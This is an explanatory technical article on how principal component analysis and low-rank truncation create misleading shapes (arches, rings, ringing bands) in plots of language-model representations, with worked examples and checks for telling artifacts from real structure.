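# Artifacts of low-rank approximation mistaken for structure in learned representations

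## How a few dimensions come to stand for many

In the study of neural networks, an artifact of low-rank approximation is a shape that appears when researchers compress a network's internal vectors to a few dimensions, and that they mistake for something the network has learned. Each vector contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to visualize directly, so researchers usually reduce it to two or three and plot those. In these plots, the months of the year may form a ring, and the years of the twentieth century may lie in order along a curve. Some of these shapes reflect what the network has learned about months or years, but others would appear for nearly any smoothly varying quantity, and sometimes the compression itself produces the curve.

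### One vector per month

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector for every token, which is the token's representation at that layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,304 entries. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) got one vector for each month by giving Gemma the words "The month of the year is" followed by the month's name and keeping the vector at the last token. The twelve vectors form a table with 12 rows and 2,304 columns.

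A vector from a single prompt also reflects the prompt's wording and how the model splits text. Karkada and colleagues found that years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar vectors because Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits. Averaging over many contexts removes the influence of the wording but not of the digits.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, write the average as

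h̄(v) = (1/|S(v)|) · Σ h(i), summed over all i in S(v).

Here S(v) is the set of tokens at which the quantity equals v, and h(i) is the representation of token i. They computed such means for quantities such as the nesting depth of brackets and the indentation of code. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) computes 150 of them, one for each number of characters since the last line break.

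The mean of a group of tokens shows where the group is centred but not how its tokens are spread. Bassi and Tomar warn that the means can form a tidy row even when the tokens in each group scatter widely, or fall into separate clumps with the mean in the empty space between them. A curve through the means therefore describes only the means, and researchers have to plot the tokens as well to see whether they follow it.

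### Principal component analysis on four vectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to reduce thousands of dimensions to two or three. A small example that can be checked by hand represents the values 1 to 4 as the vectors (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Each step from one value to the next has length 1 and is at right angles to the other steps. The values have an order but no cycle.

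PCA first centres the points on the origin by subtracting the mean of the four vectors, (0.75, 0.50, 0.25), from each of them. It then finds the first principal component, which is the direction along which the points' squared coordinates have the largest sum. A point's coordinate along a direction is its inner product with the vector of length 1 in that direction (multiply entry by entry and add). For the staircase, the first principal component is (0.50, 0.71, 0.50). PCA then repeats the search among the directions at right angles to that one, finds (−0.71, 0, 0.71), and continues until no variation remains.

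| Value | Centred vector | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.75, −0.50, −0.25) | −0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 2 | (0.25, −0.50, −0.25) | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.50, −0.25) | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | (0.25, 0.50, 0.75) | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Sum of squares | 2.50 | 1.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Explained variance | 100% | 68.3% | 20.0% | 11.7% |

The signs are arbitrary, so a plot and its mirror image carry the same information. To project to two dimensions, the analyst keeps the columns for components 1 and 2 and drops the last. The resulting plot retains 88.3% of the variation.

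The share of variance that a two-dimensional plot leaves out varies widely between datasets. In a dataset of nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, described by Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) in *Principal component analysis*, the first two components explain 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so the plot leaves out less than 5%. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which examines how language models represent sums, the first two components explain 9.76% and 8.22%. That plot showed coarse clusters of digits but not the finer arrangement that other mapping methods revealed. Many analysts stop adding components once they explain 70% of the variance, a cut-off that Jolliffe and Cadima call subjective.

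A high share of explained variance can also be misleading. Bassi and Tomar report that one component explains over 90% of the variance among their bracket-depth means at middle and late layers, and they interpret this as a one-dimensional curve. But in their similarity table for layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean for depth 0 points in a different direction from the others, and the means for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. A single outlier can account for most of the variance among eleven means, so the component may only separate "no brackets" from "some brackets" rather than track depth.

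### The same operation on a table of similarities

Instead of listing coordinates, one can list how similar every pair of vectors is. The similarity matrix of the four centred vectors holds their inner products:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| 3 | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.625 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

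Multiplying this matrix by the column for component 1, (−0.85, −0.35, 0.35, 0.85), gives the same column multiplied by 1.71. A column with that property is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor is its eigenvalue. The columns for components 2 and 3 are also eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 0.50 and 0.29, which are the sums of squares from the PCA.

This holds for every dataset, and the reason is the singular value decomposition. Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, introduces it with a picture: a matrix turns the circle of all vectors of length 1 into an ellipse, and the input directions that land on the ellipse's axes are themselves at right angles. In symbols, any centred table X, with one row per item, factors as X = U L Aᵀ. The columns of A are the principal directions, the columns of U are lists with one number per item, and L is a diagonal matrix of stretch factors in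 decreasing order. Two lines of algebra then give the equivalence that Jolliffe and Cadima set out:

- The PCA coordinates are XA = UL.
- The similarity matrix is XXᵀ = U L² Uᵀ, so its eigenvectors are the columns of U and its eigenvalues are the squares of the stretch factors.

Scaling each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue thus reproduces the PCA coordinates. Keeping the first two principal components and truncating the eigendecomposition of the centred similarity matrix to its two largest eigenvalues are one operation. (With cosine similarities the same is true, provided the analyst scales the vectors to length 1 before centring them.)

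The similarity matrix therefore determines the plot up to rotation and reflection, so two otherwise unrelated networks will give the same picture if their items have the same pattern of similarities. Karkada and colleagues note that the coordinates recover the centred inner products exactly when all components are kept, so any loss comes from truncation. The number of items also limits the number of components. The vectors for the twelve months, once centred, span at most 11 dimensions of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space.

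Truncation also gives the low-rank approximation with the smallest total squared error. The truncated points have a smaller sum of squared distances to the corresponding points of the staircase than any other four points in a plane. That sum is 0.29, the contribution of the missing component. Likewise, the truncated similarity matrix differs from the full one by the smallest sum of squared entry errors possible for a matrix of its rank.

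### Why the best approximation can have the wrong shape

On the staircase, neighbouring values are always 1 apart. In the flat plot, the distances between neighbours are 0.87, 0.71 and 0.87, while the distance from end to end is 1.71 against a true 1.73. Fitting the large spreads well reduces the squared error most, so least squares has kept the longest distance almost intact while shortening the middle step by 29%. Someone measuring the plot would wrongly conclude that values 2 and 3 are unusually alike. The four points also form an arch, with the ends up and the middle down, although no plane contains the three original steps.

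*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported circular arrangements of months and weekdays in the top two components of language models' representations. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plotted month and weekday vectors from layer 8 of Mistral 7B in three components and found that the ring also rises and falls along the third, so the circle is its projection onto the first two. The months keep their order in three dimensions, but the two-component plot is not enough to support a claim that requires an actual circle, such as a proposed mechanism that works by rotating it.

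The component with the most variance can also reflect something other than meaning. When Karkada and colleagues applied PCA to Gemma's vectors for US states, the leading component mainly picked out states whose names take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, and they left it out of their maps. Very different datasets can also have the same principal components. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) show this with a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

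### Waves as building blocks

A Fourier mode is a sine or cosine wave of one frequency, and adding enough of them in the right amounts reproduces any list of numbers. Suppose eight items sit evenly around a circle. Each has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the rest. At a distance of d steps, that similarity equals

0.250 + 0.427 cos(45°·d) + 0.250 cos(90°·d) + 0.073 cos(135°·d).

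The four terms add to 1 at d = 0 and to 0.250 + 0.302 + 0 − 0.052 = 0.5 at d = 1. From d = 2 onward they add to 0. The slow wave, which goes around once, produces the broad contrast between near and far, and the faster waves sharpen it. Leaving out the fastest wave changes the zeros at d = 3 and d = 4 to −0.05 and 0.07, a small example of ringing.

When items lie around a circle and their similarity depends only on the distance between them, PCA finds components that are exactly sine and cosine waves. Each frequency gives a sine and a cosine component with equal variance, except that the highest frequency gives only one component when the number of items is even. Plotting the lowest-frequency cosine against the lowest-frequency sine produces a circle.

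The staircase also produces waves, even though the quantity it represents is not circular. Its first component is proportional, up to sign, to the cosines of 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° and 157.5°, which form half a wave. The second component is one full wave, and the third is one and a half. So a sinusoidal component is poor evidence that the underlying quantity repeats.

### Three verdicts on a shape

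An *artifact of the projection* is a shape that the full vectors lack. A researcher who calls a shape an artifact is predicting that it will change or vanish when more components are included or when distances are measured in the original space. The researcher cannot conclude anything about the network from that label. Artifacts can also come from the choice of what to project, which can shape a picture as much as the projection can. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) recovers curved arrangements of colours from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses vectors as a few active features out of a long list. The paper attributes the arrangements to features being active together, not to the features' directions. But exploratory inspection guided the choice of both the features and the colours in the plots, so that choice may also have shaped the arrangements.

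*Generic geometry* is really present in the model's vectors, but any smooth ordered quantity would produce it. A researcher who calls a shape generic is claiming only that the representations change gradually with the quantity, and should expect the same shape from other equally smooth quantities. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* uses a related test from neuroscience, by Elsayed and Cunningham, to check whether a pattern is stronger in real recordings than in artificial data with the same means and correlations.

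A pattern that is not an artifact may still be a generic feature of smooth curves. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) analyzes the curve traced inside InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a line's orientation changes. It finds 58.9% of the variance in the slowest Fourier mode, 18.3% in the next and 12.0% in the third. The last two figures are 470 and 314 times those from a null model of one pure wave plus noise, which is good evidence that the faster waves come from the network. But almost any smooth closed curve other than a perfect circle contains faster waves, so the comparison is little evidence of anything specific to orientation.

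The curve in a projected staircase can be partly real and partly an artifact. After three steps of length 1, the staircase's ends lie 1.73 apart, while a straight path would put them 3 apart. The vectors therefore do bend, as they would for any quantity whose every step takes a new direction. The arch's flatness and uneven spacing come from the projection.

*Specific structure* reflects something about one concept that would not hold for another, or it plays a part in the model's computation. These two claims need separate evidence. As an example of the first, Karkada and colleagues found that the curve of years in word vectors trained on Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, which a generic account of smooth time would not predict. They traced the kinks to the large number of articles about those wars.

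To support the further claim that a model uses a shape, a researcher has to show that changing the shape changes what the model does. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that GPT-2 has circular representations too but only trivial accuracy on calendar arithmetic, so finding a circle doesn't establish that a model calculates with it. Bassi and Tomar swapped the content of the top three directions between tokens with different values. The accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained to read the value) fell at least 28 times as far as it did when they swapped random directions. They conclude that the information is concentrated in the top three directions, but leave open whether the model's output depends on them.

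The checks that separate the verdicts go in this order, with the cheap ones first:

1. Report the explained variance, then add components one at a time and see whether the curve and the bands in the similarity matrix persist.
2. Compare the shape with the arches and waves that PCA draws from smooth or shifted data, and from paths through training or through layers.
3. Run the same analysis on a null model that keeps the smoothness of the real data and lacks the claimed structure.
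4. Look for ripple in the full vectors, since training may itself have squeezed the quantity into few dimensions.
5. Try to predict the curve from the statistics of the training data alone.
6. Where the claim is that a representation is periodic, test for the period directly.
7. Intervene on the representation and measure whether the model's behaviour shifts in the way the claim predicts.

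## What truncation does to a pattern of similarity

In the previous section, removing the fastest wave introduced small negative similarities among the eight items on a circle. With more items and fewer components, truncation produces broad bands in the similarity matrix that an analyst could easily mistake for real structure. The bands are easiest to derive for points on a circle, where every step has an exact formula.

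### Why the components of a circle are waves

Suppose 150 points are equally spaced around a circle, 2.4° apart. Each point has a vector with 150 entries, one for each position on the circle. The vector for point i is 1/√10 (about 0.316) at ten consecutive positions around the circle, starting at i, and 0 elsewhere. Each vector therefore has length 1, and the similarity of two points is the number of positions where both vectors are nonzero, divided by ten. Neighbours have similarity 0.9, points five steps apart have 0.5, and points ten or more steps apart have 0. No similarity is negative, and similarity to a given point does not rise and fall repeatedly around the circle.

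Two points d steps apart have similarity f(d). Because similarity depends only on d, the similarity matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front.

To see what its eigenvectors are, multiply the matrix by a column whose entry j is cos(2.4°·k·j), a wave that goes around the circle k times. Entry i of the result is the sum of f(d)·cos(2.4°·k·(i + d)) over all distances d. Points at distances d and −d have the same similarity, and their two cosines add to 2·cos(2.4°·k·i)·cos(2.4°·k·d). The factor cos(2.4°·k·i) therefore comes out of the whole sum, and the rest no longer depends on i:

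λ(k) = Σ f(d) · cos(2.4°·k·d), summed over the 150 distances.

The result is the original wave multiplied by λ(k), so the wave is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ(k). The same steps work for sines. The eigenvalue λ(k) is also the Fourier coefficient of the similarity kernel at frequency k, which measures how much of that wave the kernel contains.

The argument does not depend on the particular f. Every similarity kernel on a circle has the same waves as eigenvectors, and the choice of kernel affects only their eigenvalues and therefore the order in which PCA lists them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves a more general version for word embeddings (vectors learned from how often words occur together). If a group of symmetries leaves those co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the group determines which functions make up the embeddings. These functions are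 Fourier modes for the rotations of a circle and spherical harmonics, the corresponding waves on the surface, for a sphere. The paper uses spherical harmonics to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects inside language models.

For the 150 points, the constant wave has eigenvalue 10. The two waves that go around once have eigenvalue 9.86 each, the next two have 9.43, and the next two have 8.76. The eigenvalues fall to 0 for waves that go around fifteen times, and no faster wave has an eigenvalue above about 0.5. The eigenvalues sum to 150 because there are 150 vectors of length 1.

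### Five components out of 150

Gurnee and colleagues used a construction of this kind to explain ringing. They took a circle of unit vectors in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to the rest, and projected them onto the top five eigenvectors of their similarity matrix. These are the constant wave, a pair of waves that completes one cycle around the circle, and a pair that completes two. Truncation discards all the faster waves because their eigenvalues are smaller.

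After truncation, the inner product of two points separated by an angle t is

(10 + 19.71 cos t + 18.87 cos 2t) / 150.

Dividing by the value at t = 0 gives the cosine similarity. The five eigenvalues lie within 6% of one another, so treating them as equal changes little and leaves a formula that is easy to check by hand:

s(t) = (1 + 2 cos t + 2 cos 2t) / 5.

At 72°, which is 30 points away, the two cosines are 0.309 and −0.809, so the sum is 1 + 0.618 − 1.618 = 0. The similarity reaches its minimum of exactly −0.25 at 104.5°, where cos t = −1/4. It then rises to (1 − 2 + 2)/5 = 0.2 at the opposite point, 75 steps away. Keeping seven components adds 2 cos 3t to the sum and changes the divisor to 7.

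| Steps apart | Angle | All components | Five components | Seven components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 24° | 0 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 48° | 0 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 72° | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 45 | 108° | 0 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 144° | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 75 | 180° | 0 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

With seven components, the first zero moves in to 51.4°, about 21 points away, and the first trough moves to about 74°, with a depth of about −0.23. The similarity between opposite points also changes sign, so an analyst might conclude from the five-component plot that the network represents opposite points as similar, and from the seven-component plot that it represents them as opposed. The full vectors of opposite points are orthogonal. Truncation is just as misleading for nearby points, since the full vectors of points ten steps apart are also orthogonal, but their five-component versions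 have a similarity of 0.83.

The cosine also doesn't show how much of each vector truncation removes. The five components hold only 32% of the vectors' total sum of squares. For the actual eigenvalues, the trough is −0.24 as a cosine, but only −0.08 as a dot product of the truncated vectors before they are scaled back to length 1.

Centring the vectors first, as PCA does, makes the bands deeper. It removes the constant wave, so the same two pairs of waves become the top four components, and their cosine similarity is (cos t + cos 2t)/2. The minimum is still at 104.5°, but it is now −0.56, and the similarity returns to 0 at the opposite point. Two analysts who keep the same two pairs of waves can therefore report quite different negative similarities if only one of them centred the vectors. The figures below are for uncentred vectors unless otherwise stated.

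The same truncation appears as ripples in a plot of the points. The points form a flat ring when the once-around pair of waves supplies the two axes. Adding one of the twice-around waves as a third axis makes the ring rise and fall twice, a shape that *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* compares to a Pringle crisp.

A three-axis plot shows only part of the truncated curve. In all five dimensions, the points are evenly spaced along the curve and equally far from the origin. Gurnee and colleagues prove the stronger result that a single linear map still carries every truncated point to the next one around the circle. A perfectly regular curve, or a rotation that moves points along it, is therefore not evidence that the analyst's truncation preserved its shape.

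### The Dirichlet kernel and the Gibbs phenomenon

The five-component formula has a shorter form, sin(2.5t) / (5 sin(0.5t)). For any odd number r of components with equal eigenvalues, it becomes

s(t) = sin(rt/2) / (r sin(t/2)).

Apart from the factor r, this is the Dirichlet kernel, the equally weighted sum of all waves up to some frequency. With n points on the circle, its first zero is n/r steps away and its first trough is about 1.43·n/r steps away. As r grows, the trough gets shallower and approaches −0.217.

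Cutting off the fast waves in any pattern replaces the similarity at each distance with a weighted average of the similarities at all distances. The weights follow a Dirichlet kernel centred on that distance. Some of them are negative, so an average of positive similarities can be below zero. If the original pattern is a single narrow peak, the averages reproduce the Dirichlet kernel whatever the exact shape of the peak, so two networks with different narrow peaks would show the same bands.

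The best-known consequence of this averaging is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a function jumps from one level to another, a sum of finitely many of its Fourier modes overshoots the upper level and undershoots the lower one, each by about 9% of the jump. Adding more modes narrows the lobes of the Dirichlet kernel but leaves the area under each almost the same, so the overshoot moves closer to the jump without getting smaller.

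The effect causes practical problems in many fields. *Convolution Based Self Attraction and Loading* (2026), a paper on computing how the ocean's own weight and gravity affect sea level, describes it for sums of spherical harmonics. Setting the sea-surface height to zero over land creates a jump along every coastline, and the truncated sum oscillates there. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), a scanner has time to record only a limited range of spatial frequencies, so every unfiltered image has ripples beside sharp edges. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance artefacts* explains that increasing the resolution makes these ripples thinner, but the overshoot stays at about 9% of the difference in signal across the edge.

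People can mistake these ripples for anatomy. According to *Did you know?*, a guide to preparing diffusion MRI data, ringing near tissue boundaries can look like several bundles of nerve fibres running in different directions. *Artifacts in cardiac T1 and T2 mapping techniques* describes how ringing produces a dark band in the heart wall, which people reading the scans sometimes attribute to motion.

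The similarities of gradually changing vectors cannot jump, so the 9% figure does not apply directly to a similarity matrix. The inner products of one unit vector with two others differ by at most the distance between those two. If neighbours have similarity 0.9, that distance is √0.2, or about 0.45, so adjacent entries in a row of the matrix differ by at most that much. The 9% figure would apply to a table of ones and zeros that records which points lie within ten steps of each other. For similarities with a narrow peak, the relevant number is the Dirichlet trough of −0.22 to −0.25, which is more than twice the size of the Gibbs overshoot.

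The absence of a jump also means that the bands do eventually fade. *The Kernel Polynomial Method*, a review of a numerical technique in physics, describes the same behaviour for closely related series, where a plain cut-off produces oscillations near kinks in a function and stronger ones near jumps. The ten-position example has kinks at its peak and where its similarity reaches zero. The table shows how the example's first trough changes as the number of components grows, next to the trough for exactly equal eigenvalues.

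| Components kept | Sum of squares kept | First trough, ten-position example | First trough, equal eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | −0.24 at 44 steps | −0.25 at 44 steps |
| 7 | 44% | −0.21 at 31 steps | −0.23 at 31 steps |
| 15 | 78% | −0.11 at 16 steps | −0.22 at 14 steps |
| 29 | 91% | −0.01 at 13 steps | −0.22 at 7 steps |

At five and seven components the two agree closely, because the shortest wave retained is still much longer than the width of the peak. By 29 components the sum includes nearly every wave that contributes substantially to this kernel, and almost no ringing remains. Retaining 78% of the sum of squares, more than the 70% at which many analysts stop, still produces a trough of −0.11 that is absent with the full vectors.

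### Broad and smooth similarity

Ringing is strong when the waves just beyond the cut-off are about as large as the ones just inside it. In the ten-position example with five components, the last pair kept has eigenvalue 9.43 and the first pair dropped has 8.76. If similarity declines gradually over much of the circle, the eigenvalues fall quickly and truncation removes much less.

Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline describes how often pairs of months, and pairs of years, occur together in text. For the months they add up the contributions of successive years, since a mention of April may go with last January or the next one. If the exponential falls by a factor of e over a distance σ, on a circle of circumference 2, the eigenvalue of the wave that goes around k times is proportional to

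1 / (1 + σ²π²k²).

When σ = 1, half the circumference, the once-around pair holds 59% of the variance after centring, the twice-around pair 16% and the next pair 7%. Cosine similarity computed from the top four components, which hold 75% of the variance, falls to −0.58 near the far side of the circle and then rises by only 0.002 before the opposite point, too little to see in a plot. For the narrow kernel, centred and cut to the same four waves, the similarity falls to −0.56 and then rises almost to zero.

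The smooth case still has negative similarity, most of which comes from centring rather than truncation. With every component included, opposite points have a similarity of −0.48, because centred vectors sum to zero. Truncation lowers this to −0.58. Any centred data of this kind should therefore show a single negative region far from the diagonal, whereas ringing also makes the similarity rise back towards positive values beyond that region.

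All these examples assume that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues derive this ordering for the exponential kernel and use it to explain why two-component plots show circles and open loops while three-component plots show ripples. The ordering fails if the similarity contains a real repeating pattern at a high frequency, because that pattern increases the eigenvalue of one fast wave and can make it the largest.

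### Points on a line

For years, line positions and counts, the last value is not next to the first. If similarity still depends only on distance, every diagonal of the similarity matrix is constant, but the rows no longer wrap around. This is a Toeplitz matrix, which differs from a circulant matrix only in the corners, where the wrapped entries would be.

For long rows, the corners matter little. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, rely on the known result that the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a banded Toeplitz matrix approach those of the corresponding circulant matrix as the matrix grows. A banded matrix has only zeros beyond a fixed distance from the diagonal. In general, the squared difference between the Toeplitz and circulant matrices, summed over all entries and divided by the number of rows,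 shrinks to zero as they grow. This guarantees that their eigenvalues agree as a group, for instance in their averages, but not that they agree individually. Zhu and Wakin (2016), in *On the Asymptotic Equivalence of Circulant and Toeplitz Matrices*, prove individual agreement for certain types of Toeplitz matrix. For a wider class, they prove it for the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and a truncated plot depends on the largest.

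Let each point in a row of 150 have similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its immediate neighbours and 0 with the rest. The eigenvectors of this matrix also have an exact formula, with entry j of eigenvector k proportional to sin(180°·k·j/151). The first is half a wave, the second a whole wave and the third one and a half waves, much like the components of the four-step staircase in the previous section. Each frequency supplies only one component here, whereas on a circle each supplies two with equal eigenvalues.

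Keeping five of these components again produces ringing, because their eigenvalues are nearly equal. The similarity of points i and j is the difference of two Dirichlet kernels. One depends on the distance i − j, as on the circle, and the other on i + j, as if the row were reflected at its ends. The bands therefore bend near the ends. The inner product first reaches zero about 25 steps from a point in the middle of the row, but about 38 steps from the first point. The ends of the range are enough to cause this widening, though an analyst could read it as a sign that a network represents extreme values more coarsely.

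The ends of the range can also change the frequencies. Karkada and colleagues solve the case of an exponential kernel on a line and find that the components are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies are not whole or half numbers. If similarity decays by a factor of e over half the range, their equations give about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles across the range for the first three components. The decay length and the ends of the range determine these frequencies, so a value such as 0.65 is not a sign of a special cycle in the data.

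### Checks on the analyst's truncation

The easiest check is to plot the similarity matrix of the full vectors next to that of the truncated ones. If the bands appear only in the second plot, the projection made them. Sampling noise that is independent from item to item raises the diagonal of the full matrix but barely changes the other entries, so a colour scale that runs up to the diagonal can make real bands too faint to see. Leaving the diagonal out of the colour scale avoids this. It also helps to list the eigenvalues on either side of the cut-off, since ringing is strongest when they are nearly equal.

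The next check is to vary the number of components. For a narrow peak, the first trough lies about 1.43·n/r steps away, where n is the number of points and r is the number of components, so its position multiplied by r stays nearly constant. In the equal-eigenvalue case the product is 5 × 43.5 = 218 at five components and 7 × 30.8 = 216 at seven. A band that moves inward in this way as components are added comes from the cut-off. Its position also depends on n, so a separate test changes the range of values. On a circle, components should be added in pairs, because keeping a cosine without its matching sine gives the points unequal lengths, and their similarity then no longer depends only on distance.

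Bands from a real period stay near the same distances when the number of components changes. Suppose 80% of the similarity among the 150 points comes from the ten-position pattern and 20% from a cosine that repeats every ten steps. The cosine repeats 15 times around the circle, and its two waves each have eigenvalue 15, larger than any of the others, so they become the top two components. Bands then appear within a step of distances 10, 20 and 30 whether the analyst keeps two, seven or nine components, while the broad bands from truncation shift.

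But a band that appears only after many components are included may still be real. If the repeating part supplies 5% of the similarity rather than 20%, its eigenvalue is 3.75, and its waves come sixteenth and seventeenth. A plot of fifteen components would miss the period but still show a trough from truncation. The test of a band is whether it stays in place once the components that produce it are included.

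Brain imaging offers a version of this test. Ferguson, Petridou and colleagues (2018), in *Detailed T1-Weighted Profiles from the Human Cortex Measured in Vivo*, looked for the layers of the cortex in scans of the same three people at two voxel (three-dimensional pixel) sizes, 0.8 and 0.5 millimetres, and analysed possible ringing. The spacing of ringing scales with voxel size, so its peaks should shift between the two kinds of scan, while a layer of tissue should stay in the same place.

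A third check replaces the abrupt cut-off with a gradual one. Fejér weighting multiplies the eigenvalue of the wave that goes around k times by 1 − k/(m + 1), where m is the highest frequency kept. For the five-component example the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the similarity becomes

(1 + (4/3) cos t + (2/3) cos 2t) / 3.

The weighted similarity never falls below zero, so the negative bands are gone. It touches zero at 120° and rises to 0.11 at the opposite point, leaving a small bump. But the peak is wider, and the similarity falls to one half after 23 steps, compared with 18 for the plain truncation. To apply the weights to a plot of points rather than to the matrix, the analyst multiplies each coordinate by the square root of its weight.

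*The Kernel Polynomial Method* recommends a different set of weights, named after the mathematician Dunham Jackson. Among weights that never produce negative values from positive ones, these give the narrowest peak by one measure of width. With three frequencies, counting the constant one, the Jackson weights are 1, 0.71 and 0.25. The bump at the opposite point shrinks to 0.03, but the distance to half-height grows to 25 steps. The peak can be wider at half-height yet narrower by the review's measure because that measure also counts the far side of the circle, where the bump is. *Accurate Density of States Estimation* (2026), which compares ways to estimate how a matrix's eigenvalues are distributed, uses the same weights and also reports that they broaden fine features.

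If the full similarities are all zero or positive, they remain so after Fejér weighting. A negative band that survives the weighting therefore means that the full, uncentred similarities are negative somewhere. But a band that disappears may still have been real, because the weighting also smooths away narrow features of the data.

If a network has already compressed the quantity into a few dimensions, these checks can rule out the analyst's projection as the cause of the bands, but they cannot show that the quantity itself repeats. Suppose a network stores the 150 points in the five-component form from the start. The full similarity matrix then has the trough at 44 steps, and the sixth eigenvalue is zero, so adding components leaves the bands in place, just as it would if the period were real. Fejér weighting would erase the bands even though they are present in the network's vectors. The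 character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku are close to this case, since six components capture 95% of the variance.

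## Arches and waves in smooth or shifted data

Adding components removes the bands that truncation creates, but it does not straighten an arch. A point's coordinates on components 1 and 2 don't change when the analyst computes more components, so the staircase's arch looks the same in the full and truncated analyses. The arch comes from the order of the items and from PCA's requirement that each component be orthogonal to the earlier ones.

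### Why the second component turns back

Suppose items have a natural order, such as size or date, and their scores on the first principal component rise steadily along it. Their scores on the second component must sum to zero because PCA centres the data. PCA also makes the components uncorrelated, so if each item's two scores are multiplied together, the products must sum to zero too.

The second component's scores add up to zero, so they must change sign somewhere. Suppose they did so only once, from negative to positive between items 40 and 41. The first component's scores rise along the sequence, so subtracting a number c between its scores for those two items gives a list that changes sign at the same place. Multiplying this list by the second component's scores, entry by entry, gives no negative products and some positive ones, so their sum is positive. But the sum must be zero, because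 the second component's scores add up to zero and are orthogonal to the first's. The second component must therefore change sign at least twice, for instance by being high at both ends and low in the middle.

This argument holds even when the data has no cycle and isn't smooth. Smoothness explains why the component usually changes sign only twice. A component captures a lot of variance when similar items get scores of the same sign, and in smooth data similar items are neighbours. Each extra sign change separates some neighbours and reduces the variance captured. The leading components therefore tend to have one sign change, then two, then three.

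Suppose an analyst collects a model's vectors for ratings from "terrible" to "excellent". The first component runs from bad to good, and the second separates both extremes from the middle. Almost any curved path through the ordered ratings would produce this second component, so it does not by itself show that the model represents intensity. A clean arch in a plot of the two components does show that the path bends, because vectors along a straight line would leave only noise for the second component.

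### The arch as a formula

The staircase has exact waves for any number of steps. With n values, entry j of component k is proportional to cos(180°·k·(j − ½)/n). Writing a for the angle 180°·(j − ½)/n, the first three components are proportional to cos a, cos 2a and cos 3a. Two standard identities connect them:

cos 2a = 2(cos a)² − 1

cos 3a = 4(cos a)³ − 3 cos a

If x is cos a, the second component is the parabola 2x² − 1 and the third is the cubic 4x³ − 3x. For the first value of the four-step staircase, a is 22.5° and x is 0.924, so 2x² − 1 is 0.707, which is cos 45°.

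The waves from PCA also differ in size. On a long staircase, the second and third waves are one half and one third the size of the first, so the arch is half as tall as it is wide. The three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Plotted together, they form a twisted curve that looks like part of a spiral.

A plot of one sinusoid against another is a Lissajous curve, and the arch is the simplest case. The plot of component 3 against component 2 crosses itself at a = 30° and a = 150°, where cos 2a is 0.5 and cos 3a is 0 both times. On a staircase of 100 values, numbers 17 and 84 nearly coincide at this crossing, although the first component puts them far apart. An analyst who saw only this plot could conclude that the network confuses the two numbers.

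The cosine also crowds values together at the ends of the range. The first tenth of the values takes up 2.4% of the first component's width, while the middle tenth takes up 15.6%. Every step on the staircase has the same length, so this crowding doesn't measure how finely the network distinguishes extreme values.

An analyst can check whether the bend reflects a second variable in two ways. One is to fit the second component as a curved function of the first and examine the residuals. A separate variable would give different second scores to items with nearly the same first score, so the items would scatter around the arch. The other is to repeat PCA on a different range. For a staircase of the numbers from −50 to 50, the arch turns at 0, which could be mistaken for special treatment of negative numbers. On the range −20 to 80, the arch turns at 30, whereas a bend caused by the sign of the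 number would stay at 0.

### Oscillations from smoothness and from shifts

In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) attributes oscillating components in data without oscillations to two properties, smoothness and shifts in time or space. In their commentary on the paper, Dyer and Kording describe slow change over time and space as nearly universal. The same reasoning applies to a network if we treat the value of the quantity as time and each entry of the vectors as a recorded signal. The data are then smooth if each entry changes gradually with the value, and shifted if different entries respond in the same way but to different values.

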